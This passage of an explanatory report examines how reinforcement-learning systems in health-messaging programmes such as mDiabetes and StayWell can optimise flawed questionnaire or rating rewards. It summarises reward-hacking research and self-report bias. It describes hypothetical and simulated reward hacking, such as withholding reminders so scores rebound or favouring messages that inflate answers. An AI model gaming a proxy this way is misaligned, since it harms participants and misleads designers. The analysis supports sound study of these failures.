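A point for knowledge counted the same as a point for exercise, although learning a fact is usually easier than changing a habit. Suppose a message about the complications of diabetes raises the knowledge score by one point in 40% of people, and an exercise message raises the activity score by one point in 10%. The average rewards are 0.4 and 0.1, so the system would favour the knowledge message. But if a point of activity prevents ten times as much diabetes as a point of knowledge, the exercise message prevents 2.5 times as much diabetes as the knowledge message.

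This bias is limited because a person who reaches the top knowledge score cannot earn more points for it. Further points would then have to come from other categories. But two of the five mDiabetes scores measured knowledge, so they accounted for up to 4 of the 10 points that lasting improvement could earn, and a 25-week programme might use much of its time collecting them. Under a rises-only formula, participants who forgot a fact and relearned it would earn the points again. The large knowledge gains in the 2023 analysis are consistent with such a bias, but knowledge might well improve most under any sensible choice of messages.

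A reward that counts only rises in score gives no credit for helping people stay at the top score. For example, someone who exercises daily might have the top activity score of 3, but a 50% chance of slipping to 2 next week unless they receive a reminder. If falls count as negative, the reminder adds half a point to the reward on average. If only rises count, it adds nothing, because staying at 3 and falling to 2 both earn zero.

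A system that plans ahead could even learn to withhold the reminder. Suppose a participant who slips has a 60% chance of returning to 3 the following week. With γ = 0.9, withholding the reminder earns 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27 points over the two weeks, while sending it earns none. The system could learn this without any concept of relapse, given enough examples to learn that a score of 2 leads to more future reward than a score of 3.

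Missing answers could also distort the reward, because the system received none when someone didn't reply. For example, message A might lead 30% of people to improve by a point and message B only 20%, while 30% of people reply after A and 60% after B. If people who improve are as likely to reply as others, A's average reward is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 points and B's is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the system would choose B even though A helps more people.

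Counting falls in score as negative does not correct this, because the improvement still goes unrecorded when people don't reply. A formula that counts only rises makes it worse, because each extra reply is another chance for an unreliable answer to increase the reward. In mDiabetes, the delay between a message and its question might have weakened the effect, but a message that annoyed people could still have made them less likely to answer the following week.

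### Choosing the message that looks best

A learning system compares many messages and sends the ones that appear to work best. Selecting messages this way adds a separate error, even if the measurements are right on average.

Suppose a programme has 20 messages whose true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each measured effect is the true effect plus an error with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the true effects and the errors both follow a bell curve, the measured effects have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24 points. The highest of 20 values from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the message with the highest measured effect appears to gain about 1.87 × 2.24 = 4.2 points.

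Most of that gain is error. True differences account for 1² ÷ (1² + 2²), or one fifth, of the variance in the measurements, so the expected true effect is one fifth of the measured effect, or about 0.8 points for the winning message. That message won partly because it is good and partly because its error happened to be large and positive.

Choosing the message with the highest apparent gain is still better than choosing at random, which would gain nothing on average. The truly best of the 20 messages would gain 1.87. With 1,000 messages, the chosen message would appear to gain about 7.2 and truly gain about 1.4, so choosing from more messages increases both the true gain and the amount by which it is overestimated.

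Random error shrinks as the system sends the same message more often. With four measurements of each message, the standard deviation of the error falls from 2 to 1, and the apparent winner has a measured gain of 2.6 points and a true gain of 1.3. A bandit corrects some of these mistakes automatically, because it keeps sending the apparent winner, whose average then falls. But if a message consistently makes people overstate their exercise, more answers only make the inflated estimate more precise.

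Multi-step learning also involves this kind of selection, because its formula takes the highest value predicted for any action at the next step. Random errors in the predictions tend to make the highest one too high, and the algorithm then trains the network on it. The second copy of the network in mDiabetes did not remove this bias, because the algorithm still picked the highest of that copy's predictions.

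### What researchers have proved about reward hacking

Computer scientists use the term *reward hacking* when a system optimises an imperfect proxy and does badly on the true reward, the one its designers really care about. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy could be completely safe from this. They call two rewards hackable if there are any two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

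J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the average totals that a policy earns under each reward.

The paper illustrates the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the clean rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points to the owner, and the proxy gives 1 point for each, the two rewards never rank any two choices of rooms in opposite orders. But if the kitchen is worth 3 points, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, while the owner would prefer the kitchen. Adding questionnaire scores with equal weights carries the same risk. If one point of activity is worth more to health than two points of knowledge, the sum wrongly ranks a two-point gain in knowledge above a one-point gain in activity.

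The main theorem covers the set of all policies that can choose actions at random in any proportions. A proxy is unhackable over this set only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same total.

The condition is so strict because the system can choose messages at random. Suppose message A has no effect, message B gets people to walk to the temple, which is worth 1 point to their health, and message C gets them to jog, which is worth 2. The questionnaire covers jogging but not walking, so the proxy values are 0, 0 and 2. If the system must always send the same message, the proxy and the true reward never rank two messages in opposite orders. But switching from always sending B to sending C 40% of the time and A 60% of the time raises the average proxy reward from 0 to 0.8 and lowers the average true reward from 1 to 0.8.

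The general proof uses the fact that a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If the system can adjust these frequencies freely and the two rewards do not agree completely, some adjustment will increase one reward and reduce the other.

Skalse and colleagues also have a more hopeful theorem. They argue that for a limited list of policies, such as those that always send the same message to people with the same scores, there is always a proxy that differs from the true reward without contradicting it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by requiring enough variety among the policies. With only two policies, for example, any proxy that distinguishes them must rank them either the same way as the true reward or the opposite way. Even the corrected theorem only establishes that a suitable proxy exists, and a designer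 would still have to find out whether a particular questionnaire provides one.

The proof of hackability shows only that a harmful change of policy exists, and a learning system may never make that change. In the example with three messages, a system that kept increasing its proxy reward would end up sending C every time, which is also the best choice for health. Skalse and colleagues call their definition strict and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

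*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is easier to apply to a real programme. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a system that optimises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy.

In mDiabetes, the static messages could serve as the base. The 2025 evaluation shows no sign of reward hacking in this sense, although it could have missed a small harm. The conclusion might also change with a different base, because the learned policy could have matched the static messages but done worse than the warm-up rule.

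Designers can also limit the damage by stopping training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the proxy and the true reward as directions and measures the angle between them. A designer who knows how large that angle could be can calculate when further training might start to lower the true reward. In simulations, stopping at that point prevented every such decline, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. A health programme would also have to estimate the angle, which requires some knowledge of how messages affect actual behaviour or health.

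### Two simulations with health-related rewards

In a simulation, researchers can measure the true reward directly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, created nine flawed proxies across four simulated settings: traffic, COVID policy, an Atari game and glucose control. They trained systems on each proxy, varied how capable the systems were, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks, and measured the true reward. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks got larger.

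The glucose experiment used a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, the system received the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and chose how much insulin to give. Its proxy reward came from a medical measure of the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The true reward was the expected cost of treatment, including insulin and hospital visits, because Pan and his co-authors took the viewpoint of a patient with little money.

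Larger networks reduced the health risk more than smaller ones, but they also used more insulin. The researchers assumed that an emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin $0.32, so preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. They calculated that the larger networks' treatment cost more overall.

The proxy in this experiment was therefore the health measure. The patient's health risk fell, but a cost that the reward left out rose. Many patients would gladly pay more to avoid a dangerous episode, and for them the larger network would be better. The experiment shows the risk of omitting a goal from the reward. A messaging programme also places demands on participants, such as the time they spend answering questions, which the mDiabetes reward did not include.

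In the glucose experiment the change was gradual, but in four other cases behaviour changed abruptly once the networks reached a certain size, so tests on smaller networks alone would have given little warning. One of these systems controlled a car joining a motorway and used average traffic speed as its proxy reward. Small networks let the car merge, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road. This kept the other cars moving quickly but left the stopped car's passengers stuck and raised the average journey time.

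A second finding, more important for questionnaires, is that the true reward could suffer even when it was positively correlated with the proxy. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation early in training and again when the proxy reward was highest. In most cases it was clearly positive both times, though lower the second time. Researchers often check a questionnaire by comparing its scores with step counts or another objective measure. A good correlation before the programme starts is useful evidence, and the most highly correlated proxies in the simulations caused no problems. But a good correlation cannot rule out a message that raises scores more than it improves behaviour.

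In the other simulation, Adorno, Moharir and Kandala modelled a person whose loneliness drifts over time (*Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, 2026). Comfort brings immediate relief, but repeated comfort causes hidden harm that accumulates. The researchers trained some agents to maximise engagement and others to maximise long-term wellbeing. The agents trained on engagement learned to provide quick relief without improving the person's underlying loneliness.

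This outcome depends heavily on Adorno and colleagues' modelling assumption that repeated comfort causes harm. It therefore illustrates how such a failure could work but is not evidence that supportive messages make real people lonelier. Even without hidden harm, a similar policy could result from a reward that counts rises in a weekly loneliness questionnaire score and ignores falls. If comforting messages lift a person's score for a few days and the effect then wears off, the score goes 1, 2, 1, 2, and each temporary rise earns another point.

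### How much a system can learn from a few dozen answers

The systems in these simulations could learn from far more examples than a messaging programme can. A simulated patient produces a glucose reading every five minutes, or 288 a day, while the average mDiabetes participant answered fewer than 20 questions in the whole study. Learning to stop a car on a slip road, or to let someone relapse so that they can recover, takes many examples of what happens several steps after an action.

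The system can learn some of the simpler biases from much less data. As a rough guide, the figures below show how many trials a researcher would need, in each of the invented examples above, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two messages at the usual 5% significance threshold.

| Comparison | Average rewards | Trials needed for each message |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge message or exercise message | 0.40 and 0.10 | about 30 |
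| Vague question or clear question, with no real effect | 0.32 and 0.18 | about 190 |
| Message with more replies or message with more benefit | 0.12 and 0.09 | about 1,600 |

A real difference can be just as hard to detect. If one message earns 0.05 points more than another, and answers are as unreliable as in the first noise example, the researcher would need about 1,050 answers for each message. A bandit changes its choices without a significance test, so this figure is only a rough guide. With limited data, a system could learn to favour knowledge over exercise long before it could identify the better of two exercise messages.

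Fewer than 20 answers from one person are too few to learn even the largest of these differences for that person. mDiabetes pooled its participants, which gave each of its networks roughly 1,800 answered weeks. That would be plenty for comparing broad categories of message, but perhaps provides only about one answered week for each possible pair of messages.

Kinsey and colleagues fitted a simple prediction model to the mDiabetes data. Its accuracy on new data rose from 52.5% to 58% when they gave it separate parts for knowledge, food and physical activity, which suggests that answers followed somewhat different patterns in the three areas. This does not show that the algorithm sent too many messages about knowledge, because that would require a record of the messages it chose.

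Scarce data protects a programme better against elaborate reward hacking than against crude forms. It does little to protect against messages that inflate people's questionnaire answers, because the system can learn to prefer them as quickly as it learns to prefer messages that bring real improvement.

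## Why reported behaviour can improve when actual behaviour does not

Kinsey and colleagues treated a rise in a participant's activity score as a sign that the last message had improved that person's exercise, but a score can rise for other reasons. For example, a villager might go for a brisk walk on three days every week. One week she receives the mDiabetes message urging daily exercise, and the next week she is asked how often she exercised, with "daily" first among the answers. She may give a healthier answer than she would have a week earlier, even though she has walked the same amount.

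### Four routes to a healthier answer

The first route is *recall error*, the difference between what people did and what they remember doing. Few people count their walks, so most have to estimate. The villager might ordinarily forget one of her three weekly walks. After a message about walking, she may remember all three and perhaps add one from the week before. Remembering the forgotten walk corrects an error, but either change raises her score as though she had exercised more.

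Her answer may also reflect *social desirability*, the tendency to give answers that other people will approve of. *Effects of social approval bias on self-reported fruit and vegetable consumption* (Miller, Abdel-Maksoud and colleagues, 2008) describes a form of it in nutrition research, where people answer in line with expected norms. The villager might round three days up to "alternate days" to seem health-conscious. Rounding up raises her score over time only if she starts to do it more, as she might after weeks of health advice from the programme that sends the questions. The tendency could also weaken, since some people may find it easier to admit to an inactive week on WhatsApp than to the interviewer who took their first answers.

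People can also learn from the messages which answer the programme expects. The villager may not have known that health workers recommend daily exercise until she got the message, a week before she saw "daily" at the top of the list. Psychologists call such cues *demand characteristics*. They can influence even people who don't want to impress anybody, because someone unsure whether an errand counts as exercise may choose the answer that seems expected.

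*A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, a 2026 review of trials that tried to get adults to eat more fruit and vegetables, raises this concern about every trial it covers. All the trials relied on people's memories of what they had eaten, and most asked only one or two questions. The reviewers were somewhat reassured because the control groups had received similar information about the benefits of fruit and vegetables. The final mDiabetes interviews had the same protection, since both groups had received months of similar advice. The weekly scores had less protection, because an exercise message led to an exercise question the next week.

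The last route is *response shift*, a change in the personal standard people use to judge themselves. A villager who walks to the temple every morning might at first answer "never" when asked how often she exercises, because the question does not mention walking. After a message recommends the same walk, she may decide that it counts as exercise and answer "daily". She remembers accurately and answers honestly both times, but her idea of exercise has changed.

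Response shift can also hide an improvement. A person who learns that exercise should be brisk and last half an hour may stop counting gentle strolls, and so report less exercise even though she has started doing more. Response shift is most likely when questions use vague words. The mDiabetes interviewers asked people whether they were currently physically active, and a villager's understanding of "active" could easily change over six months of messages.

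### Which errors create a false effect

Inaccurate answers do not always mislead an evaluation. Suppose a trial compares people who receive messages with a control group, and the messages have no effect. Everyone in both groups exercises for 100 minutes a week.

With *random error*, each person's report is equally likely to be 30 minutes too high or 30 minutes too low. With *constant bias*, everyone adds 30 minutes. With *differential reporting*, the error differs between the intervention and control groups, as when the control group adds 30 minutes and the group that received messages adds 50.

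| Error in the reports | Control group's average | Message group's average | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Constant bias | 130 | 130 | 0 |
| Differential reporting | 130 | 150 | 20 |

The first row holds only on average. In a single trial, one group may by chance contain more people who overstate their exercise. This would typically produce a difference of about 6 minutes in either direction with 50 people in each group, and about 2 minutes with 500. The false effect of 20 minutes in the last row stays the same however many people take part.

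Keogh, Carroll and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical issues related to dietary intake as the response variable*, give a general formula. They write about diet, but it applies equally to exercise. If T is a person's true behaviour, the report Q is

Q = α₀ + α₁·T + ε

Here α₀ is an amount that people add whatever they did, α₁ stretches or shrinks the true figure, and ε is random error that averages zero. If the true averages are μ₁ in the control group and μ₂ in the intervention group, the average difference between their reports is

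(α₀₂ − α₀₁) + α₁₂·μ₂ − α₁₁·μ₁

The second number in each subscript stands for the group. When both groups misreport in the same way, the expression reduces to α₁·(μ₂ − μ₁), which is zero if the intervention has no effect. Shared errors can still distort a real effect. For example, if α₁ is 0.5, a true gain of 20 minutes appears as a gain of 10.

Differential reporting can also hide a benefit. Suppose the messages raise exercise from 100 to 110 minutes and also teach people to estimate it better, so that the message group over-reports by only 10 minutes while the control group still over-reports by 30. The message group then reports an average of 120 minutes and the control group 130, so the messages appear to reduce exercise.

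The error can also change over time, as Aaby and Siddique (2021) point out in *Effects of differential measurement error in self-reported diet*. Researchers can easily overlook this when they compare people with their earlier selves. Systematic errors cancel out in such comparisons only if people misreport to the same extent at the start and at the end. *Feasibility and Effectiveness of Online Physical Activity Advice*, which reports a trial with Dutch employees, argues that its systematic errors cancel out because the researchers analysed changes in activity. The researchers did compare the reports with activity-monitor data, and both showed a fall in activity. But they had monitor data only for the intervention group, so they could not check whether the two groups misreported differently.

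The mDiabetes reward was also a change in score, so an error that grew between two answers counted as improvement. As with unreliable answers, this would affect the ranking of messages only if the error differed between messages. It might well differ, because "exercise daily" reveals the best answer to the next question, while a tip on fitting a walk around farm work may not.

### Reported activity and measured activity

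Prince, Adamo and colleagues (2008), in *A comparison of direct versus self-report measures for assessing physical activity*, reviewed 173 studies of adults that used both kinds of measure. In the studies they could compare directly, the most common device was the accelerometer, a motion sensor worn on the body. Across the 148 studies that reported correlations, the average correlation between self-reports and direct measures was 0.37. Differences in what people reported therefore accounted for only about a seventh of the differences in the direct measurements (0.37 squared is 0.14).

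A correlation does not show whether people report too much or too little. If everyone overstated their exercise by an hour, the correlation would still be perfect. Prince and colleagues therefore also compared average self-reported and directly measured activity in 74 studies that used the same units for both. Self-reports were higher in 60% of the comparisons. They were on average 44% higher than accelerometer measurements, both in mixed groups and in groups of men. In groups of women they were 138% higher on average, but about half of that figure comes from a single comparison with a gap of 4,024%.

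Some of the gap comes from the devices. Accelerometers miss swimming and most arm movements. Doubly labelled water, which estimates the body's total energy use by tracking marked hydrogen and oxygen, includes energy spent at rest and on digestion. Reports from mixed groups were 9% lower than its estimates. The gaps also tended to be larger for vigorous exercise than for light or moderate activity, so programmes could not apply a single correction to everyone's answers.

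These comparisons show how much self-reports and device measurements differ in general, but testing whether an intervention changes that gap requires both measures in both arms of a trial. *Developing a complex intervention for diet and activity behaviour change* reports both for a pilot of UPBEAT, a randomised trial of a lifestyle programme for pregnant women with obesity. At 28 weeks of pregnancy, women in the programme reported 34 more minutes of moderate or vigorous activity a day than the control group (95% confidence interval 9 to 59). When measured by accelerometer, the difference was −2 minutes (−9 to 5).

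Differential reporting would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. The questionnaire results cover 110 women and the accelerometer results only 75, so differences between these samples could explain some of the gap. The programme might also have encouraged activities that accelerometers miss, such as swimming. But 14 of the extra minutes reported were leisure walking, which the devices should detect, and the accelerometers showed no clear gain in light activity either. The correlation between the two measures fell from 0.28 at the start to −0.07 at 28 weeks, although this fall could be due to chance.

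*Effectiveness of text messages for decreasing inactive behaviour* describes a smaller pilot trial in people with knee arthritis. Twelve of the 18 people who received messages said they had become more active, compared with 4 of 19 in the control group. These answers had little relation to changes in the time they spent moving, as recorded by a device. The trial was too small to establish how much the messages affected reporting and how much they affected behaviour.

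In other trials, accelerometer readings have agreed with what participants reported. *Using Internet and Mobile Phone Technology* evaluated an automated activity programme whose users reported a larger increase in activity than the control group did. Accelerometers also recorded about 20 more minutes of moderate activity a day in the programme group. A reported increase in exercise can therefore be real, but questionnaire answers alone do not show whether it is.

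### Reported salt and salt in urine

Trials of low-salt diets have a better reference measure. Most dietary sodium leaves the body in urine, so a 24-hour urine collection can estimate a day's intake without relying on memory. *Dietary reference values for sodium*, a 2019 review from the European Food Safety Authority, describes a pooled analysis of five large American studies that compared reported sodium intake with these urine estimates. When people filled in a questionnaire about how often they ate various foods, the reported sodium was 28% too low for men and 39% too low for women. When they recalled everything they had eaten on a single day, it was 4% too low for men and 13% too low for women.

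Some of the shortfall occurs even when people describe their meals accurately. *Validation of the Updated GloboDiet Version by Protein and Potassium Intake*, a German test of dietary interview software, found reported sodium 37% to 47% below the amount in urine. One likely reason is that the nutrient database did not include all the salt people add while cooking. A programme that persuaded families to cook with less salt could therefore improve their diets without changing their recorded intake much.

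An error that applies equally to everyone cancels out when researchers compare groups, so the more important evidence is about the error within each arm of a trial. *Lifestyle interventions influence relative errors in self-reported diet intake* (Espeland et al., 2001) analysed data from 900 people with high blood pressure in TONE, a trial in older adults. The trial assigned people to usual care, weight loss, sodium reduction, or both weight loss and sodium reduction, and collected dietary recalls and urine samples for up to three years.

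Reported sodium, relative to the urine measurements, was about 10% lower among people assigned to the combined programme. If this group and the usual-care group had both eaten 3,000 mg of sodium a day, and the usual-care group had reported it correctly, the combined group would have reported about 2,700 mg. The programme would have appeared to cut sodium intake by about 300 mg a day even though both groups ate the same amount.

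Espeland et al. found no such bias in the group assigned to sodium reduction alone, so knowing that the programme aimed to reduce salt intake was evidently not enough to distort the reports. People who were also trying to lose weight may have felt more pressure to report eating less of everything, but the study did not establish this.

The interventions also changed the pattern of individual errors. Before the trial, people who misreported sodium tended to misreport potassium as well, which would happen if they forgot whole snacks or meals. Among those assigned to reduce sodium, the two errors became unrelated. *Statistical Issues in Analyzing 24-Hour Dietary Recall and 24-Hour Urine Collection Data* (2001), which uses data from the same trial, warns that results based on recalls may not be comparable with results based on urine.

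Smoking programmes can also use biological tests. Smokers breathe out more carbon monoxide than non-smokers, and their saliva contains cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. Both tests can mislead, because carbon monoxide clears within about a day and nicotine gum also produces cotinine. To judge a programme, researchers need to know how many people in each group falsely claim to have quit. Suppose 20% of each group have stopped smoking, and another 5% of the control group and 10% of the message group falsely say they have. The reported quit rates are 25% and 30%, so the messages appear to have helped. If the false claims were 10% in both groups, both reported rates would be 30%.

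### When a question changes behaviour

In the cases above, only the answer changes. Asking a question can also change the behaviour itself, which researchers call the *question-behaviour effect*. A weekly question about exercise might make people notice how little they do, or remind them that exercise is good for them.

*Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised studies, with about 104,000 participants in total, that compared people who had been questioned or measured with people who had not. The average effect on behaviour was 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09). The effect was the same size in self-reports and in objective records, such as attendance at a screening appointment, so it does not seem to be only a change in how people answer.

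The estimate for physical activity was larger, at 0.21, but it came from five studies with fewer than 1,200 people in total. At the start of the UPBEAT pilot, daily moderate or vigorous activity had a standard deviation of about 20 minutes. On that scale, an effect of 0.21 would be about 4 minutes a day, and an effect of 0.06 would be about 1 minute.

Even the smaller figure may be too high. Miles and colleagues found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. Six of the 43 studies had preregistered protocols, which commit researchers to a plan before they see the results. These six had an average effect of −0.02, with an interval of −0.07 to 0.04, while the other 37 averaged 0.09. The preregistered studies were mostly about other behaviours, such as attending health checks and drinking alcohol, so they do not rule out an effect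 on exercise.

In *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015) estimated a larger effect, 0.24, from 116 tests. They studied questions about what people intended or expected to do, and found larger effects for behaviours that are easy and socially desirable. In a commentary on the review, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) compared it with their own earlier review and concluded that the case for using such questions in public health was limited. The mDiabetes exercise question, however, was about past behaviour. For questions about behaviour alone, Miles and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.06, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.20, so there may be no effect.

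If the mDiabetes questions did get people to exercise more, participants would have benefited, but the algorithm could have wrongly attributed the rise in their exercise scores to whichever message it had recently sent, and rewarded that message. Only the AI group received weekly questions, and it finished level with the static group, so any lasting effect of the questions was probably small unless something else offset it.

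### Why programmes still ask

Programmes ask people about their behaviour because asking is cheap and convenient, and because direct measures miss a good deal. Prince and colleagues note that direct measures also cost more, take more time and intrude more on participants. Kinsey and colleagues contrast mDiabetes with earlier phone apps that tracked activity automatically, which required patients to agree to be recorded. The WhatsApp questions in mDiabetes let participants decide each week whether to respond, and also covered food and knowledge of diabetes, which a motion sensor cannot measure. Answers can add information even about exercise, such as whether people walked for work or for pleasure and how hard it felt.

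Questions are particularly good for measuring knowledge. If a message teaches someone the answer to a question about the causes of diabetes, it has succeeded as long as the person understands and remembers the answer. Giving away the best answer to a question about exercise, however, makes the response a less reliable measure of how much the person exercises.

Pain and mood are experiences, so a person's own account is usually the most direct measure available. A normal heart rate would not prove that someone who reports severe pain is mistaken. But people can give answers that they think a nurse wants to hear, and their standards can shift. After a year of chronic pain, a patient may rate a sensation 6 that they would once have rated 8. The lower score would mislead a programme that tries to reduce the sensation itself, but it could reflect a real improvement for one that helps people live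 with pain.

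## Systems rewarded by users' ratings of messages, mood and effort

Some programmes ask people to rate how helpful a message was, how they feel, or how much effort they put into a task, rather than to report what they did. The system calculates its reward from this rating. A rating takes seconds to give and reaches the system within hours or days.

Even if everyone answered accurately, these ratings would differ in how much they reveal about health. A mood rating would record part of what a depression programme is meant to improve. An effort rating would describe something the person did, which may or may not lead to better health. A helpfulness rating would record only the person's opinion of the message, and someone can sincerely find a message about walking helpful without walking any more as a result.

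### Messages that people find helpful

*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) used helpfulness ratings as the reward in a four-week study of messages about exercise. Of the 93 people who enrolled, mostly young adults at a university, 54 took part actively. Each day they answered short questions about things such as mood, stress and confidence, and wrote a few lines about their situation. An app then showed them one message, which they rated from 1 (not helpful) to 5 (very helpful). The contextual bandit learned only from this rating.

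Each message used one of four techniques: asking people to track their activity (self-monitoring), describing the benefits of a walk (gain framing), describing the harm of skipping one (loss framing), or mentioning how others were doing (social comparison). Every day the app randomly picked one of five methods for choosing the technique and writing the message. Some methods used fixed templates, and others used a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots.

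| What chose the technique | Message | Ratings | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Template | 181 | 2.62 |
| Bandit | Template | 191 | 2.76 |
| Language model | Language model | 188 | 3.79 |
| Language model with access to earlier messages | Language model | 198 | 3.89 |
| Bandit | Language model | 183 | 3.79 |

Messages written by the language model scored about one point higher than templates, but the bandit added no detectable benefit. Templates chosen by the bandit scored 0.14 points higher than templates chosen at random (rough 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.40).

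Hofer and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between participants. Its estimate for the language model with the bandit is 0.20 points higher than for the language model alone, with an interval of about −0.05 to 0.45. However, the statistical model also appears to adjust for technique. The bandit only chose the technique, so this adjustment could remove the effect of its good or poor choices. The simple averages are therefore a better guide to whether the bandit helped.

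The bandit also had little room to improve scores. In the adjusted model, gain framing scored 0.23 points higher than self-monitoring, while social comparison scored 0.22 lower and loss framing 0.30 lower. Always using gain framing would therefore beat choosing at random by only about 0.3 points. The language model already used gain framing in 60% to 70% of its messages when it chose the technique itself.

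A bandit could do better by learning which technique suits which person, but this one may not have been able to. Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Physical Activity and Tailored Behavior Change Messaging*, a companion paper, write its prediction as

E[r | x, a] = x·β + γₐ

Here x is the person's answers that day, β is the weight given to each answer, and γₐ is the average effect of technique a. The term x·β is the same for every technique, so it cannot affect which one has the highest prediction. A bandit of this form would therefore learn to favour the same technique for everyone. Another equation in the paper lets a technique's effect depend on the person's answers, so the version in the app may have been more flexible. Even then, it would have had little basis for matching techniques to answers, because Song and colleagues found no clear evidence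 that the best technique varied with them.

In interviews with nine participants, people said they wanted replies that addressed what they had written. One described writing a whole paragraph and being told to record the minutes they had walked. A high rating may therefore mean that a message made someone feel heard, which could help keep them in a programme but doesn't show that they exercised.

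Loss-framed messages had the lowest average rating, at 2.93. They may also be poor at getting people to exercise, and Hofer and colleagues describe earlier evidence on them as inconsistent. But a warning can be unpleasant to read and still lead someone to exercise. A system rewarded for helpfulness ratings would learn to avoid such warnings whether or not they worked.

The interviewees' opinions also shifted when the messages stayed the same. They ranked ten messages they had received, then ranked them again after learning how the app had produced each one. Messages from the language model that had no access to earlier messages fell from an average rank of 3.5 to 4.1, while the bandit's templates rose from 7.2 to 6.6. With only nine people, these shifts could easily be noise.

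### From liking a message to wanting to exercise

The first version of Song and colleagues' paper described a seven-day pilot with five people. Participants rated their acceptance of each message from 1 (not acceptable) to 5 (liked very much), and the bandit used this rating as its reward. They also reported how motivated they felt at that moment, but the bandit did not learn from that answer.

The researchers measured longer-term motivation at the start and end with the BREQ-3, a questionnaire about people's reasons for exercising. They assumed that a message affects acceptance, which then affects motivation. They planned to test this link by checking whether people who gave higher acceptance ratings had larger gains in motivation. The plan also named daily step count as an outcome.

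A later version of the paper reports BREQ-3 results for 28 people in the four-week study. None of the 24 items changed significantly after correction for the number of tests. The two largest changes, both significant before the correction, were a fall of 0.68 points in guilt about not exercising, on a scale from 0 to 4, and a rise of 0.46 in agreement that exercise is a waste of time. The study ran during final exams, which could have affected how students felt about exercise.

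Even a clear change in motivation would have revealed little about the bandit. Every participant received a mixture of all five kinds of message, so the researchers could not attribute a change over the month to any one kind, and there was no group without messages.

Neither paper gives an estimate of how helpfulness or acceptance related to motivation. With 28 people, the researchers would have had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.5 or stronger. The papers also don't report step counts or any other measure of activity, so they don't show whether the messages that people found most helpful led to more exercise.

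### Mood as part of the outcome

A mood rating is a more natural reward for a programme that treats depression, because low mood is a symptom. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) reports a three-arm trial of this reward in StayWell, a 60-day text-message programme in the United States. The final sample had 1,121 adults.

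In the adaptive arm, an algorithm chose tips from six categories, including enjoyable activities, coping with distress and relationships. It could also send no tip. Three hours after each tip, a text asked people to rate their current mood from 1 to 9. The rating itself was the reward, so the system optimised for high moods rather than rises in mood. A separate statistical model for each person predicted the next rating from the category and timing of the tip, the day of the week, the past week's average mood and the recent messages.

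In the random arm, the category and time of day were chosen at random. Participants in the control arm received the mood questions and replies to their ratings, but no tips.

The trial measured depression with the PHQ-8 questionnaire and anxiety with the GAD-7, at the start and after 60 days. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues expected the adaptive arm to improve most and the control arm least. Across the three arms combined, depression scores fell by 25% and anxiety scores by 24%, with no significant differences between the arms.

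The trial had no arm without texts, so the fall in scores does not show that the texts worked. People often join a mental health study when they feel particularly bad, and many would have improved anyway. A trial of this size would also probably not detect a benefit from the algorithm smaller than about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers removed 97 people in the adaptive arm because a coding error had stopped them from receiving the algorithm's messages as intended. This could have made the arms less comparable, though probably not by much if the error affected people regardless of how they were doing.

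In an exploratory analysis, people who started with minimal or mild depression benefited from the algorithm. This is the most encouraging result for mood as a reward, but the researchers had not planned the comparison, and a subgroup can show a benefit by chance. If the overall difference between the arms was close to zero, a benefit for people with milder symptoms would mean that those with worse symptoms did no better with the algorithm, or did slightly worse.

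The algorithm may simply have done little to tailor the tips to each person, which would explain the null result. People received each category of tip, or no tip, an average of 8.1 to 8.5 times in the random arm and 8.0 to 8.4 times in the adaptive arm. In both arms, the number of times any one person received a category ranged from 1 to 18. An algorithm that had found strong individual favourites would have sent some people far more of one category than chance would. The null result could also mean that raising someone's mood for an afternoon does little for depression.

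The algorithm might still have learned which days or times suited each tip, which would not show in these totals. But it had little data for this, because it learned about each person separately and had 19 choices: six categories at three times of day, plus no tip. Over 60 days, that is about three days per choice. StayWell is therefore only a weak test of mood as a reward, because the algorithm may hardly have optimised mood.

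With more data, the timing of the rating could become a problem. The PHQ-8 covers the past two weeks and includes sleep, appetite and concentration as well as mood. A tip about finding ways to laugh might lift someone's mood within three hours, while advice to set boundaries in a difficult relationship might lead to an awkward conversation that day and relief a month later. An algorithm that scores each tip only by the next mood rating would favour the tip about laughter, even if the advice about boundaries did more to relieve the person's depression.

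### Counting ratings instead of reading them

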